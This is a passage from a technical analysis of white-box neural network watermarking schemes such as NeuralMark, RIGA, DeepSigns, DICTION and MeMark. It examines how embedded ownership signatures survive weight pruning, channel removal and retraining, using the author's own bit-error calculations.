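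The argument against starts from how few those weights are. Suppose r weights contribute to a bit's sum. Let μ be their average contribution in the right direction and q the typical size (root mean square) of a contribution. If an attacker zeroes a share p of the weights at random, the bit-error formula from the previous section becomes

P(flip) ≈ Q( √r × (μ/q) × √((1 − p)/p) ).

If μ/q is 0.1 and pruning removes 80% of the weights that carry a bit, the bit has a 2% chance of flipping if it was spread over 1,600 weights and a 31% chance if it was spread over 100. Training can compensate by shifting the chosen weights further towards their bits, but the fewer weights there are, the further each one has to shift.

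### Secret positions

A key can also determine which weights carry the signature. Feng and Zhang (2020), whose scheme Yao and colleagues summarise, use one to pick weights pseudo-randomly and spread the signature over several layers. Keeping the positions secret stops an attacker from concentrating damage on the marked weights, but it doesn't protect them from ordinary magnitude pruning. Because the positions are random, zeroing the smallest 80% of a layer's weights zeroes about 80% of the marked ones, unless the owner has made those weights large, as Tondi and colleagues do.

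Free choice of positions also weakens the ownership claim. In an attack described by Yao and colleagues, a rival takes a trivial key, under which each bit is the sign of one weight, and hashes it to get a 256-bit signature. The rival then searches the stolen layer for 256 weights whose signs match that signature and presents their positions as the secret. Any large layer has enough positive and negative weights for this to work.

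Yao and colleagues' scheme, NeuralMark, closes the gap by deriving the positions from the signature. The owner hashes the key to get the signature, lines up repeated copies of it with the list of the layer's weights, and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. The owner repeats this filtering on the remaining weights, for four rounds in total by default, then averages the weights that are left in groups and multiplies the averages by the key.

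For example, with 16 weights and the signature 1010, the first round keeps the odd-numbered weights and the second keeps weights 1, 5, 9 and 13. A rival whose signature is 0110 ends up with weights 3, 6, 11 and 14, none of which the owner uses.

A hash produces about as many ones as zeros, so each round discards about half of the weights. In a layer of 589,824 weights, four rounds leave about 36,900, six leave 9,200 and eight leave 2,300. Yao and colleagues found that resistance to pruning declined slightly as they added rounds, which they attribute to the smaller groups behind each average. The formula above predicts the same thing. (The later version of their paper calls the effect negligible.)

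### Four schemes under random pruning

Yao and colleagues tested four schemes on two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, by setting a random share of the marked layer's weights to zero. The schemes were NeuralMark, the Uchida scheme, the greedy scheme, and VoteMark, which adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of NeuralMark's bits still matched as sparsity rose, and the Uchida scheme and VoteMark were also robust. The greedy scheme was the weakest. Yao and colleagues suggest that it depends on a few important weights and does worse when pruning removes them.

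The important-weights argument was about smallest-first pruning, so this result does not refute it. At 40% sparsity, smallest-first pruning would leave the largest 5% of the weights untouched, whereas random pruning zeroes about 40% of those weights. Random pruning therefore removed the greedy scheme's main advantage.

Random pruning zeroes 40% of the weights behind every signature, so that loss alone doesn't explain why the greedy scheme came last. Having fewer weights behind each bit would explain it, and so might the way the scheme selects its weights. Yao and colleagues report that training with the greedy scheme took 47 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 24 for an unmarked network, and attribute the difference to the sorting that selects the weights. If the verifier sorts the suspect network's weights again, pruning changes the selection. Take a layer of 10,000 weights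 in which the top 500 carry the signature. Zeroing 40% at random removes about 200 of the 500, and a fresh sort replaces them with 200 weights that never carried the signature. Each replacement adds an unrelated number to the reading, whereas a zeroed weight would add nothing.

Removing the smallest weights first from networks carrying the same four signatures would distinguish between these explanations. Yao and colleagues pruned only in random order, so their ranking can't be applied to ordinary compression, where the greedy scheme may well do better than the others.

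Their retraining tests give some support to the idea that important weights are stable. When they adapted a marked ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 by training only the marked layer and the final classifier, the greedy signature kept 94% of its bits, compared with 86% for the Uchida scheme. In the other direction, the figures were 82% and 70%. NeuralMark kept every bit in both tests. However, the greedy scheme's networks adapted much less well, reaching 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 89% for the Uchida scheme's, so part of the signature's stability may come from the marked layer being hard to retrain.

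### What the averaging contributes

Secret positions can't help against random pruning of the whole layer, since the attacker prunes every position with equal probability. NeuralMark's good result must therefore come from something else. The obvious candidate is the averaging step, which Yao and colleagues tested by removing it. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a 256-bit signature. The "formula" column, which is not in their paper, gives values calculated from the bit-error formula with a single fitted constant, 1.03, in place of √r × (μ/q).

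| Share of the marked layer zeroed at random | No averaging: matching bits | No averaging: formula | No averaging: accuracy | With averaging: matching bits | With averaging: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 71.8% | 100% | 69.9% |
| 60% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 57.5% | 99.2% | 43.9% |
| 80% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 16.1% | 99.2% | 9.9% |

With a single constant, the formula comes within about 1.5 percentage points of all three readings taken without averaging. This tests the formula better than the Uchida experiment could, because random pruning avoids the problem of similar weights being removed together.

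With averaging, there were two bit errors at both 60% and 80%, which implies a constant of about 3 at 60% and nearly 5 at 80%, so no single constant fits both. A couple of bits with unusually small margins would produce this pattern. Either way, averaging made the signature several times more resistant to the noise.

Whether the owner needs that resistance depends on how much accuracy the attacker can give up. The averaged network started at 76.3% accuracy, so an attacker with a five-point limit like the one Lukas and colleagues use would have to stop before 40% sparsity, where every bit still matched. The version without averaging had 24 wrong bits at 40% sparsity, which would still pass Yao and colleagues' strict threshold, since it allows 30.

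Averaging matters more if the attacker prunes further and then retrains to recover the lost accuracy. At 60% sparsity, the version without averaging has 55 wrong bits out of 256 and fails the strict threshold before any retraining. It would still pass a one-in-a-million rule, which tolerates 89 wrong bits, and it would also pass at 80% sparsity, where it has 77.

### A trained network in place of the key

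*RIGA* describes a scheme that uses the whole marked layer but replaces the projection key with an extractor, a neural network of three fully connected layers. The extractor takes the layer's weights, or their averages over the filters if the layer is convolutional. It outputs either a 256-bit string or a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels.

The owner alternates between training the extractor and training the marked network. The first step adjusts the extractor so that it outputs the signature from the current weights. The second adjusts the weights so that the current extractor outputs the signature from them, while also training the network on its task. A third network is trained to distinguish marked weights from unmarked ones. Training penalises the marked network when this third network succeeds, so the marked layer ends up resembling an unmarked one.

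This procedure has an easy way out, which the paper points out: the extractor could learn to output the signature whatever its input. To prevent this, the owner also trains 500 unmarked networks, assigns them random messages, and teaches the extractor to return those messages from their weights. If F is the extractor, w the marked layer, w₀ an unmarked layer, m the signature and m₀ a random message, the extractor minimises

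d(m, F(w)) + d(m₀, F(w₀)),

where d is the same cross-entropy that the Uchida scheme uses for bits.

Using a trained extractor changes what matching bits can prove. An owner draws a projection key before training, so the key contains no trace of the signature and the bits have to come from the network's weights. A trained extractor can hold all 256 bits in its own weights and use the marked layer only to recognise that it is the right one. In that case, 256 matching bits would be no stronger evidence than a single yes-or-no decision. The binomial tail assumes that the string read from an unrelated network is independent of the signature. It doesn't apply here, even when the owner picks the signature at random, because the owner has trained the extractor on that signature.

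### RIGA under smallest-first pruning

*RIGA* reports experiments on three tasks. The sparsity figures are for all the network's weights together, so the marked layer itself could be more or less sparse.

| Task | Marked layer | Accuracy before pruning | Result, smallest weights zeroed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits (MNIST) | fully connected | 97.8% | signature tolerates up to 99% sparsity |
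| Classifying faces by gender (CelebA) | convolutional | 96.2% | signature tolerates up to 99% sparsity |
| Rating food reviews (Amazon) | part of an LSTM, a network for sequences such as text | 83.3% | BER about 0.20 at 95% sparsity, with accuracy near 40% |

A BER of 0.20 is about 51 wrong bits. For a projection scheme, this would still be overwhelming evidence under the one-in-a-million rule, though it would fail Yao and colleagues' threshold. But the network has lost more than half its accuracy. The reviews are rated from 1 to 5, and versions of this network ruined by aggressive retraining scored 20–23%, so 40% is only about twice the accuracy of a useless network.

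The digit network doesn't stay useful at these levels either. When it carried a logo instead of a bit string, the logo was still clearly recognisable at 95% sparsity, but the network's accuracy had fallen sharply. These figures are therefore of little use for judging real attacks, but they would still be impressive as a measure of how well the signature survives pruning. A normally distributed layer that loses the smallest 99% of its weights keeps about 8% of its squared norm. For that layer, the projection formula predicts about 75 wrong bits out of 256, using the margin fitted to the Uchida experiment.

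### Is the extractor reading the weights?

Such survival could also occur because the extractor returns the signature from almost any input. The random messages are meant to prevent this, but they may do so less well than they appear to. A calculation that is not in the paper shows why.

An extractor could ignore its input and output a constant for each signature bit. If the bit is 1, the marked network pulls this constant, y, towards 1, while the random messages pull it towards 1 half the time and towards 0 the other half. The expected loss is −1.5 log y − 0.5 log(1 − y), which is smallest at y = 0.75. If the bit is 0, the best constant is 0.25. The verifier rounds at 0.5, so this extractor would return the whole signature from any network.

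The trained extractors did better than that on their own networks. *RIGA* reports losses of between one and four millionths for the bit strings, whereas an output of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.29 per bit. A constant output could reach such a low loss only by getting the random messages badly wrong, which the training penalises just as heavily. The extractors had therefore almost certainly learned to tell their marked layer from the 500 unmarked ones. But a layer with 99% of its weights missing resembles neither kind, and the training does not determine what the extractor should output for it. If the extractor falls back on a default, the calculation suggests that the default leans towards the signature.

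Running the extractor on an all-zero layer would help show whether the surviving signature comes from the weights or from the extractor itself. As pruning approaches 100%, the extractor's output approaches the string it gives for a layer of zeros. If that string is the signature, survival at extreme sparsity is automatic and isn't evidence about the weights. The 99% results would be much more convincing if the string matched only half the signature's bits. The test takes one pass through the extractor, but the paper doesn't report it. Reading from unmarked networks pruned to the same sparsity would be an even closer control. Both tests are especially important because the digit and face signatures also survived largest-first pruning, which leaves far less to read.

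The least robust of the three signatures gives the best evidence that an extractor reads the weights. On the food reviews, pruning changed about 51 of the bits, so that extractor's output depended on its input.

### The validity test

*RIGA* includes one test for false matches. Two owners, Alice and Bob, embed the same logo in two networks with the same design, training data and settings, and each trains their own extractor. When Alice's extractor reads Bob's network, it produces an extremely blurred image in which the logo is hard or impossible to recognise.

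The paper presents this as a worst case, which is true in one respect, since Bob's network resembles Alice's as closely as another owner's could. But the test covers only one pair of networks, and a person judged the picture by eye. The paper's own definition of validity is far stricter. It requires that a key extract the signature from an arbitrary network no more often than a random guess would produce it, which for 256 bits means once in 2²⁵⁶ tries.

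The result for a logo also doesn't carry over to a bit string. A viewer rightly discounts a faint trace of a logo because it looks like a blur. In a bit string, each output is rounded to 0 or 1, so 0.51 counts the same as 0.99, and a trace too faint to see in a picture could produce a perfect match. Reporting the extractor's raw outputs for unmarked networks, alongside the bit error rate, would show whether this happens.

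The same experimenters could have run a much larger test, because they had trained 1,024 unmarked networks to find out whether an attacker could spot marked ones. Running an extractor on all of these, provided it had not seen them in training, would have measured its false-match rate directly. Zero matches would put the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound is much weaker than one in a million, which would take about three million networks to establish this way, but it would rule out an extractor that reports a match for every network.

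*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* independently re-implemented nine schemes, including this one, on four image networks. Before any attack, the trained extractor read between 116 and 128 bits of a 128-bit signature correctly, while the other schemes read theirs perfectly or nearly so. Disguising the networks by adding dummy channels and reordering and rescaling the real ones reduced the extractor's matches to between 57 and 79 bits, close to chance.

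The paper also reports a fallback score, measured after the dummy channels were removed, for cases where the verifier can't match the layer to the owner's copy. By that score, the trained extractor matched 90–99% of its bits, while the other eight schemes stayed near chance at 33–61%. The paper treats the extractor's result as a sign that usable evidence of ownership had returned, but it could equally mean that the extractor accepts a wide range of inputs, including the right layer.

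The near-chance readings from the disguised networks are only weak evidence that the extractor doesn't always return the signature. On each of the four networks, the extractor's score was identical under all five versions of the disguise. Five different layers should rarely give exactly the same score, so the software may have recorded a default value when the layer's shape didn't fit. The paper's false-alarm check doesn't show what the extractor returns from networks without a signature either, because it used networks that carried one.

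## Signatures carried by activations

A verifier can also run chosen inputs through the network and read the signature from the activations they produce in a hidden layer. Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) introduced this approach in *DeepSigns*. They argued that activations are more flexible carriers than weights because they depend on the input as well as the network, and reported that activation signatures survive more pruning than weight signatures. The same three researchers, with two others, later found that weight signatures survive more pruning.

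### How DeepSigns writes and reads the bits

Inputs of the same class tend to produce similar activations, so in a network that recognises ten digits, a hidden layer's activations form roughly ten clusters. The centre of each cluster is a list of M numbers, one for each unit in the layer. DeepSigns stores the signature's bits in the positions of these centres.

The owner picks a layer and draws one or more classes at random to carry the signature. Each chosen class gets a random string of N bits. The owner also draws an M × N projection key A from a standard normal distribution. For a class with cluster centre μ, bit j is the sign of s_j = Σ_i μ_i · A_ij. This is the Uchida rule with the cluster centre in place of the averaged weights.

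Training adjusts the centres and adds two penalties to the task loss. The first pulls the activations of each chosen class towards its centre and pushes the centres of different classes apart. The second is the cross-entropy between the intended bits and the sigmoids of the sums. It moves each centre to where its projection gives the right bits, and the first penalty pulls the activations along with it. Rouhani and colleagues multiply both penalties by 0.01.

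To read the signature, the verifier runs a key set, 1% of the training data, through the suspect network. The verifier then averages the activations for each chosen class to estimate the class's centre, and multiplies these averages by A to get the bits.

### How pruning reaches an average

Suppose a layer has three units with average activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the key entries for one bit are +1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each average by its key entry and adding the results gives 0.5, so the bit is 1. If pruning in some earlier layer lowers the first average to 1.4, the sum becomes −0.1 and the bit flips. If pruning instead makes the second unit output zero for every input, the sum rises to 1.0. Halving all three averages leaves the bit unchanged.

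Pruning any layer up to the marked one can affect an activation signature, whereas a weight signature is affected only by pruning in its own layer. Averaging activations over many key images removes the variation between images, but not a shift that all of them share.

The bit-error formula from the earlier sections extends to this case, although none of the papers derives it. Let m be a bit's margin, |μ| the length of the average-activation list (the square root of its summed squares), and θ the angle between that list before and after pruning. If the change has no relation to the key, then

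P(flip) ≈ Q( (m/|μ|) × cot θ ).

Only the direction of the list matters. If pruning removes a share f of a layer's squared norm, it turns the layer's list of weights by an angle θ with cot θ = √((1 − f)/f), which gives the earlier formula. Each pruned layer turns the list of activations further. If the layers act roughly linearly and their errors are unrelated, each one multiplies cos θ by √(1 − f), where f is that layer's own share.

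Retraining after pruning can restore the signature or weaken it. The network's final layer is still fitted to where each class's features were before pruning, which should help to bring back an average that pruning has shifted. But the task loss doesn't reward the displacement that carries the signature, so retraining may also move the features to where they would have been if no signature had been embedded.

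### The pruning test and the length of the string

Rouhani and colleagues zeroed the same percentage of weights in each layer, starting with the smallest, and then retrained the network with those weights held at zero. In all three networks, the signature was in the second-to-last layer.

| Network | Data | Bits per chosen class | Accuracy without signature | Accuracy with signature | Reported tolerance |
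|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | MNIST | 4 | 98.54% | 98.13% | 90% |
| small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 78.47% | 80.70% | 99% |
| wide residual | CIFAR-10 | 128 | 91.42% | 92.02% | 80% |

Rouhani and colleagues give the 99% figure for CIFAR-10 in general, but elsewhere they put the limit for the wide residual network at 80%, so the 99% probably applies to the small convolutional network. The later conference version extends the 99% claim to ImageNet, but they list no hidden-layer signature for their ImageNet network, so the figure there can only apply to a mark in the network's outputs.

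The length of the string could explain much of the gap between 99% and 80%, because a list of activations can satisfy four bits with far larger margins than 128 bits. In a layer of 512 units, m/|μ| can be at most about 11 for four bits and 1.7 for 128. The table applies these upper limits to the MNIST network, where two sets of weights feed the marked layer. It assumes normally distributed weights and no retraining.

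| Share of each layer zeroed, smallest first | Angle θ | Expected wrong bits out of 4 | Expected wrong bits out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49° | under 0.01 | 9 |
| 90% | 64° | under 0.01 | 25 |
| 95% | 74° | under 0.01 | 39 |
| 99% | 85° | 0.7 | 57 |

Real margins will be smaller in both cases because the layer also has to serve the task, and the calculation ignores the activation functions. Still, the calculation shows that a four-bit string can survive a change that would ruin a long one. The three networks differ in other ways too, so their tolerances can't show how much of the gap comes from payload size. Testing 4-bit and 128-bit strings in the same network would isolate that effect.

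Rouhani and colleagues also report that whenever pruning caused a substantial BER, the network had lost much of its accuracy.

### What a four-bit match is worth

How strong a match is as evidence depends on how many classes carried a string, which neither version of *DeepSigns* reports for its experiments. The number appears to have been one. The embedding procedure in the preprint takes a single target class. Chen and colleagues describe the signatures in their accuracy comparison as 4-bit, and their DeepSigns accuracies for the MNIST and small CIFAR-10 networks are identical to those above. The demonstration code for *DeepSigns* also reads one class, the digit 0, although its string has 16 bits.

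With one class, the chance of a false match is the one in 16 given earlier for four bits. Two classes would lower it to one in 256, and it would take five to get below one in a million. The acceptance rule can make things worse. Rouhani and colleagues accept a claim if the BER is zero at any marked layer, so an owner who put an independent four-bit string in each of three layers would have an 18% chance of a false match. (They marked one layer in their own tests.)

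A four-bit test also gives a coarse measure of survival. The BER can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a string that pruning had completely scrambled would sometimes have a BER of 0 by chance.

The one-in-16 figure is only an average over owners. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the average activations of any two such networks are at most 90° apart. If they are 60° apart, a random key produces the same bit for both networks two-thirds of the time. A key therefore tends to produce similar strings for many innocent networks, and an owner whose random signature resembles those strings will see more false matches than other owners.

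Readings from unmarked networks would reveal false alarms, but Rouhani and colleagues took them only for their output-layer marks. For hidden-layer signatures, they treat the false-alarm question in the preprint as equivalent to retraining and refer to their retraining results, which come from marked networks and so can't reveal a false alarm. Chen and colleagues read both weight and activation signatures from unmarked networks and found a BER of around 0.5 for each.

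### Do activations outlast weights?

Rouhani and colleagues base their claim on the wide residual network, where the activation signature survived up to 80% pruning, compared with 65% for the Uchida scheme. The 65% comes from Uchida and colleagues' own experiment, which differed from Rouhani's in nearly every respect. It is the most pruning the Uchida signature withstood without any errors. At 80% pruning, that signature had two wrong bits out of 256, so the 15-point gap amounts to a bit error rate of 0.008.

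Chen and colleagues compared the schemes by using each to embed 128 bits in the second-to-last dense layer of a wide residual network, then zeroing the smallest weights. Both signatures withstood a wide range of pruning, but the weight signature was slightly more robust. The weight signature was also more robust on the MNIST network and the small CIFAR-10 network.

| | Activation signature, 80% | Weight signature, 65% | Direct comparison |
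|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Rouhani and colleagues | Uchida and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| Marked layer | second-to-last | early convolutional | second-to-last dense, for both |
| Payload | 128 bits per chosen class | 256 bits | 128 bits, for both |
| Where weights were zeroed | every layer | marked layer only | the model |
| Retraining | yes | no | none described |

The direct comparison is better evidence about the two carriers because it holds the network, the layer and the payload fixed. Its result also matches the angle calculation for pruning without retraining. With 80% of every layer zeroed, the marked layer's weights turn by 36°, while activations that depend on two such layers turn by 49°. The difference should be larger in deeper networks, although shortcut connections, which carry signals around some layers of a residual network, will limit it.

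Retraining is the most likely reason the activation signature did so well in the first test. It may move the class averages back towards their old directions, which would repair some of the damage from earlier layers. Retraining can repair less of a weight signature because the pruned weights stay at zero. Neither paper tests this explanation, which would require pruning networks with each kind of signature in the same way and reading the signatures before and after retraining.

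Chen and colleagues still rate DeepSigns as the best scheme overall, partly because it survived attempts to overwrite it with a second signature. Its BER stayed at zero in that test, while the weight signature's BER rose to between 0.31 and 0.53. There may therefore be good reasons to use activations, but resistance to pruning has not been established as one of them.

### DICTION: noise as the key and a trained reader

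*DICTION* (Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2022) changes both the key inputs and the way the verifier reads the bits. The inputs are noise images with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution, so the owner only has to store the mean and standard deviation and can generate as many images as needed. A network with three fully connected layers replaces the projection key and turns the activations into bits.

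The owner trains this reader together with the marked network. The reader learns to return the signature from the marked network's activations and a random string from those of the original, unmarked network. At verification, the verifier averages the reader's outputs over many noise images and rounds the averages to 0 or 1.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux embedded a 256-bit signature in the second-to-last layer of four image networks and zeroed the smallest weights in each layer. They report that the signature tolerated 90–95% pruning and that DeepSigns was more vulnerable. In the 2025 journal version, they report that their scheme tolerated up to 95% pruning and existing methods up to 80%.

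Their version of DeepSigns differs from the original in ways that could have weakened it. It stores 128 bits in each of two classes, far more than the four bits used for the original 90% and 99% claims. In the smallest network, LeNet, the marked layer has only 64 units. By the classical result mentioned earlier, 64 numbers can satisfy about 128 random sign conditions, so each 128-bit string is at the limit. It is therefore not surprising that DeepSigns already had a BER of 12.5% in LeNet before any attack.

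A second difference is which images carry the signature. Bellafqira and Coatrieux found the original description unclear and applied the signature penalty only to the key images, 1% of the training data. The demonstration code for *DeepSigns* applies it while training on all 60,000 MNIST images, so it can move the centre of a whole class. A signature that depends on moving a few images away from the rest of their class is much more fragile. Bellafqira and Coatrieux explain that the task loss favours the other 99%, so a couple of passes of retraining may bring the key images back and erase the signature.

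Bellafqira and Coatrieux's retraining results fit this account. After 50 passes, the DeepSigns signature in their tests had a bit error rate (BER) of 0.53 on the MNIST network, 0.36 on the small CIFAR-10 network and 0.21 on ResNet-18. Rouhani and colleagues had found no errors after as many as 200 passes, but they kept the learning rate from the end of training. Bellafqira and Coatrieux started at ten times that rate. DICTION had no errors in the same tests. Its use of noise images probably helps, because retraining on real images doesn't directly train the network's response to noise.

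The two schemes also take their readings at different points. Bellafqira and Coatrieux worried that ReLU outputs, which can't be negative, might never reach the centres that the signature requires, so they read DeepSigns before the activation function. Requiring M numbers to be non-negative halves the number of random sign conditions they can satisfy, from about 2M to about M, but that is still enough for 128 bits in 512 units.

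DICTION's figures are open to the same doubt as *RIGA*'s, since a trained reader may return the signature from activations that no longer carry it. The reader's training doesn't rule this out, because it includes only one unmarked network, the original, and no pruned ones. Bellafqira and Coatrieux trained 800 unmarked LeNet networks to test whether an attacker could detect the signature, but they don't report what the reader returned from them.

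### Later tests, including a spiking language model

Later tests vary widely in severity. Chistyakova and Pautov, who mark large vision models through unusually strong activations, zeroed only the smallest 20% and 40% of the weights and called 40% aggressive. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *MeMark*, pruned up to 90% of the weights in spiking neural networks. A neuron in such a network adds up incoming pulses in a quantity called the membrane potential and emits a pulse when this quantity reaches a threshold.

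MeMark assigns each bit to one neuron at one time step. When the verifier presents a secret input, the bit is 1 if that neuron's membrane potential has reached its threshold and 0 otherwise. MeMark uses no projection or averaging, so each bit depends on a single internal value.

Riaño and colleagues embedded 20 different 64-bit signatures in copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million parameters. Between 55 and 62 bits matched in each copy before any attack. A key passes if at least 51 bits match, which would happen slightly less than once in a million tries if each bit were a fair coin flip. None of 30,000 random keys passed on any of the 20 marked copies or the unmarked model, which puts the false-match rate per key below 0.01% with 95% confidence. This check is far more thorough than those for DeepSigns and DICTION.

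Pruning 90% of the weights did not change any signature bits in the 20 copies, but it raised the model's loss on held-out text from about 5.05 to 46.2. If the loss is measured in nats per token, the pruned model did much worse than one that gives each of 50,000 possible tokens the same probability, which would score about 10.8.

The perfect stability is also puzzling. About 92 of the 1,280 bits were wrong before pruning, and some of these were presumably close to their thresholds, yet none of them changed either. By contrast, each signature lost an average of 1.1 matching bits over 200 steps of retraining. One possible explanation is that pruning did most of its damage in parts of the model after the marked neurons, such as the output layer. Riaño and colleagues don't say in the main text which layers they pruned or in what order. Comparing the membrane potentials before and after pruning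 would show how close the bits came to flipping.

The results from a much smaller recurrent network, with under a million parameters, are more credible. Four marked versions had no wrong bits in their internal signatures after up to 90% pruning, and still had none when 90% pruning was followed by 250 steps of retraining.

Using ten keys in the small network, Riaño and colleagues read the same membrane potentials with the neurons' own thresholds and with a trained projection. Both methods recovered every bit when given the secret input. On unrelated inputs, which should reveal nothing, the thresholds matched 51.6% of the signature and the trained projection matched 71.5%. Their adaptation of DICTION, which reads ordinary activations, matched 57.5%. These readings come from marked networks, so they are not false-match rates for unmarked networks. But they show that a trained reader can return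 much of a signature from activations not meant to carry it.

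## Removing whole channels and filters

Nearly all the pruning tests so far set individual weights to zero. Engineers who want a faster network on ordinary hardware often remove whole channels instead, because a processor still has to store and multiply scattered zeros unless special software skips them. The effect on a signature depends on which weights are removed together. A signature averaged over filters, as in the Uchida scheme, can lose many filters with little harm, but averaging doesn't protect it against the loss of input channels.

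### Filters and input channels

The marked layer in the Uchida experiment has 64 input channels, 64 filters and a 3×3 window. Averaging the weights across the 64 filters gives 576 values, nine for each input channel.

Removing a filter removes one of the 64 weights in every average. If an engineer removes 36 filters, there are still 576 averages, each based on 28 weights, so the key can still be applied. The embedding penalty pushes all 64 weights at a position by the same amount, so every filter carries its own copy of the signature in addition to the weights it needs for the task. If the filters were identical, removing some of them would not change the averages.

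Real filters differ, so removing some of them adds noise. The bit-error formula for the Uchida scheme applies here if f is the removed filters' share of the layer's squared norm. For 36 filters chosen at random, the formula predicts about 14 wrong bits out of 256 if the margin is fitted to the smallest-first results, but fewer than one if the margin is large enough to explain why random pruning of 65% caused no errors.

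When an engineer removes a filter from the layer before the marked one, the marked layer loses an input channel. Each of its 64 filters loses the nine weights applied to that channel. The layer therefore loses nine averages, each taken over 64 weights, one from each filter.

Narrowing every layer of a network removes both filters and input channels from the layer that carries the signature. If every layer goes from 64 channels to 28, a marked layer with 3 × 3 filters keeps 9 × 28 × 28 = 7,056 of its 36,864 weights, or 19%.

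### How engineers choose channels

*Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways to score channels. One adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter, on the assumption that small weights produce an unimportant channel. The other uses the trained scale from batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations and then multiplies them by that scale. A channel with a small scale varies little, so the engineer removes it first.

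Fine-pruning, which Lukas and colleagues include among their attacks, removes the least active units first and then retrains the network. This should do fairly little damage to signatures carried by activations. A unit that is almost always inactive has an average activation near zero, so it contributes little to any bit of the signature, unless it is active for the class that carries the signature.

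When an engineer prunes input channels of the marked layer, all three scores come from the layer before it, so a channel with a low score may feed either large or small weights in the marked layer. If the scores are unrelated to the sizes of those weights, the signature loses positions more or less at random, even though the engineer chose the channels carefully.

Residual networks restrict which channels can be removed. A shortcut adds two layers' outputs channel by channel, so the two layers need matching channels. Zhao and colleagues handled this by inserting layers after these additions to mask the unimportant channels.

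### Keeping 28 of 64 input channels

Suppose an engineer keeps 28 of the marked layer's 64 input channels. This leaves 28 × 9 = 252 averages for a 256-bit signature. That can still be enough, because each bit needs only the right sign, not an exact value. By the classical result on linear classifiers, 252 numbers can satisfy about 504 random sign conditions. How much of the signature remains depends on how many of the original signs stay the same after the other channels are removed.

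Let w be the list of 576 averages, ‖w‖ its length (the square root of the summed squares), m a bit's margin and q the share of channels removed. If the removed channels hold a share q of the squared length, the earlier formula becomes

P(flip) ≈ Q( (m/‖w‖) × √((1 − q)/q) ).

The sizes of the layer and the payload determine the highest possible m/‖w‖. If all 256 sums have the same margin, the 576 averages with the smallest norm that produce them have an m/‖w‖ of about √(576/256 − 1) = 1.12. Removing 36 channels makes q 0.5625 and the second factor 0.88, so each bit flips with a probability of about 0.16, which gives roughly 42 wrong bits.

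| Input channels kept | Averages left | Expected wrong bits out of 256, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 432 | 7 |
| 40 | 360 | 19 |
| 32 | 288 | 34 |
| 28 | 252 | 42 |
| 16 | 144 | 66 |
| 8 | 72 | 86 |

An ownership claim that tolerates up to 89 errors, the limit for a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, would hold until only about eight channels were left. Yao and colleagues use a stricter limit of 30 errors, so a claim under their threshold would fail once fewer than about 34 channels remained.

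These numbers are an original estimate that no published measurement tests. They are optimistic in one respect, because the network also uses the averages for its task, which increases ‖w‖ without increasing the margins. With 28 channels left, the expected number of errors reaches 89 when m/‖w‖ falls to 0.44, which would require the part of the averages that carries the signature to make up less than about 16% of their squared length. The estimate leaves out retraining and assumes that the verifier knows which channels survived.

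Removing 36 input channels takes away 20,736 weights, or 56% of the layer. The next table compares other ways of removing the same number.

| What the engineer removes | Averages left | Weights behind each average | Estimated wrong bits out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smallest weights, one by one | nearly all 576 | varies | fewer than 1 |
| random weights, one by one | 576 | about 28 | 0–14 |
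| 36 random filters | 576 | 28 | 0–14 |
| 36 random input channels | 252 | 64 | 42 or more |

Published results support the top two rows, since the Uchida signature had no errors with 65% of the layer zeroed in either order. They don't show whether the bottom row holds, because channel removal takes all 64 weights behind 324 of the averages and leaves the rest alone, while random pruning at the same sparsity takes about 36 of the 64 weights behind every average.

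Removing this many channels from a layer is realistic. Zhao and colleagues pruned every eligible layer of three image networks at rates that averaged about 35% and could reach 66% in a single layer, then retrained for 20 to 40 passes through the data. VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 92.70% to between 91.90% and 92.72%. ResNet-164 lost more on CIFAR-100, falling from 76.80% to between 71.95% and 74.77%, but that loss would still be within the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues set. At a pruning rate of 35%, the best-case estimate for the Uchida signature is 16 wrong bits.

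### Lost weights and lost positions

The 42 errors come from lost information. Pruning also leaves only 252 numbers to match the key's 576 columns, so a verifier has to align the two before counting any bits.

The two problems can differ enormously in size. Suppose the engineer deletes only the first of the 64 input channels, which removes under 2% of the information. If the verifier puts zeros where that channel used to be, the best-case formula predicts no errors. If the verifier puts the zeros at the end instead, each remaining channel is shifted by one place, every average is paired with the wrong column of the key, and the bits come out at chance, as they would if the signature had been completely erased.

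A verifier could try different positions until the signature appeared, but each attempt adds another chance of a false match. There are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose 28 channels out of 64. If the channels are still in their original order, a match with only 42 errors is strong evidence even after trying every choice, because the chance that any of them would make an unrelated network match so well is below one in ten billion. If someone has also shuffled the channels, there are about 3 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements, and an unrelated network would probably match just as well in at least one of them. The verifier then has to find the positions without using the signature.

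The verifier can work out which channels were removed by comparing the pruned network with the owner's copy. The input images still have three colour channels, so the first layer's remaining filters keep their full size and can each be matched to an original. Those matches show which channels reach the second layer. The verifier can then compare the second layer's filters on those channels, and repeat the process up to the marked layer. Without retraining, the surviving weights are exact copies and easy to match. Retraining changes them, but two unrelated filters of similar length, treated as vectors, typically differ by about 1.4 times that length, so a filter that has moved by a fifth of its length is still much closer to its own original than to any other.

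### Reordered, rescaled and flipped units

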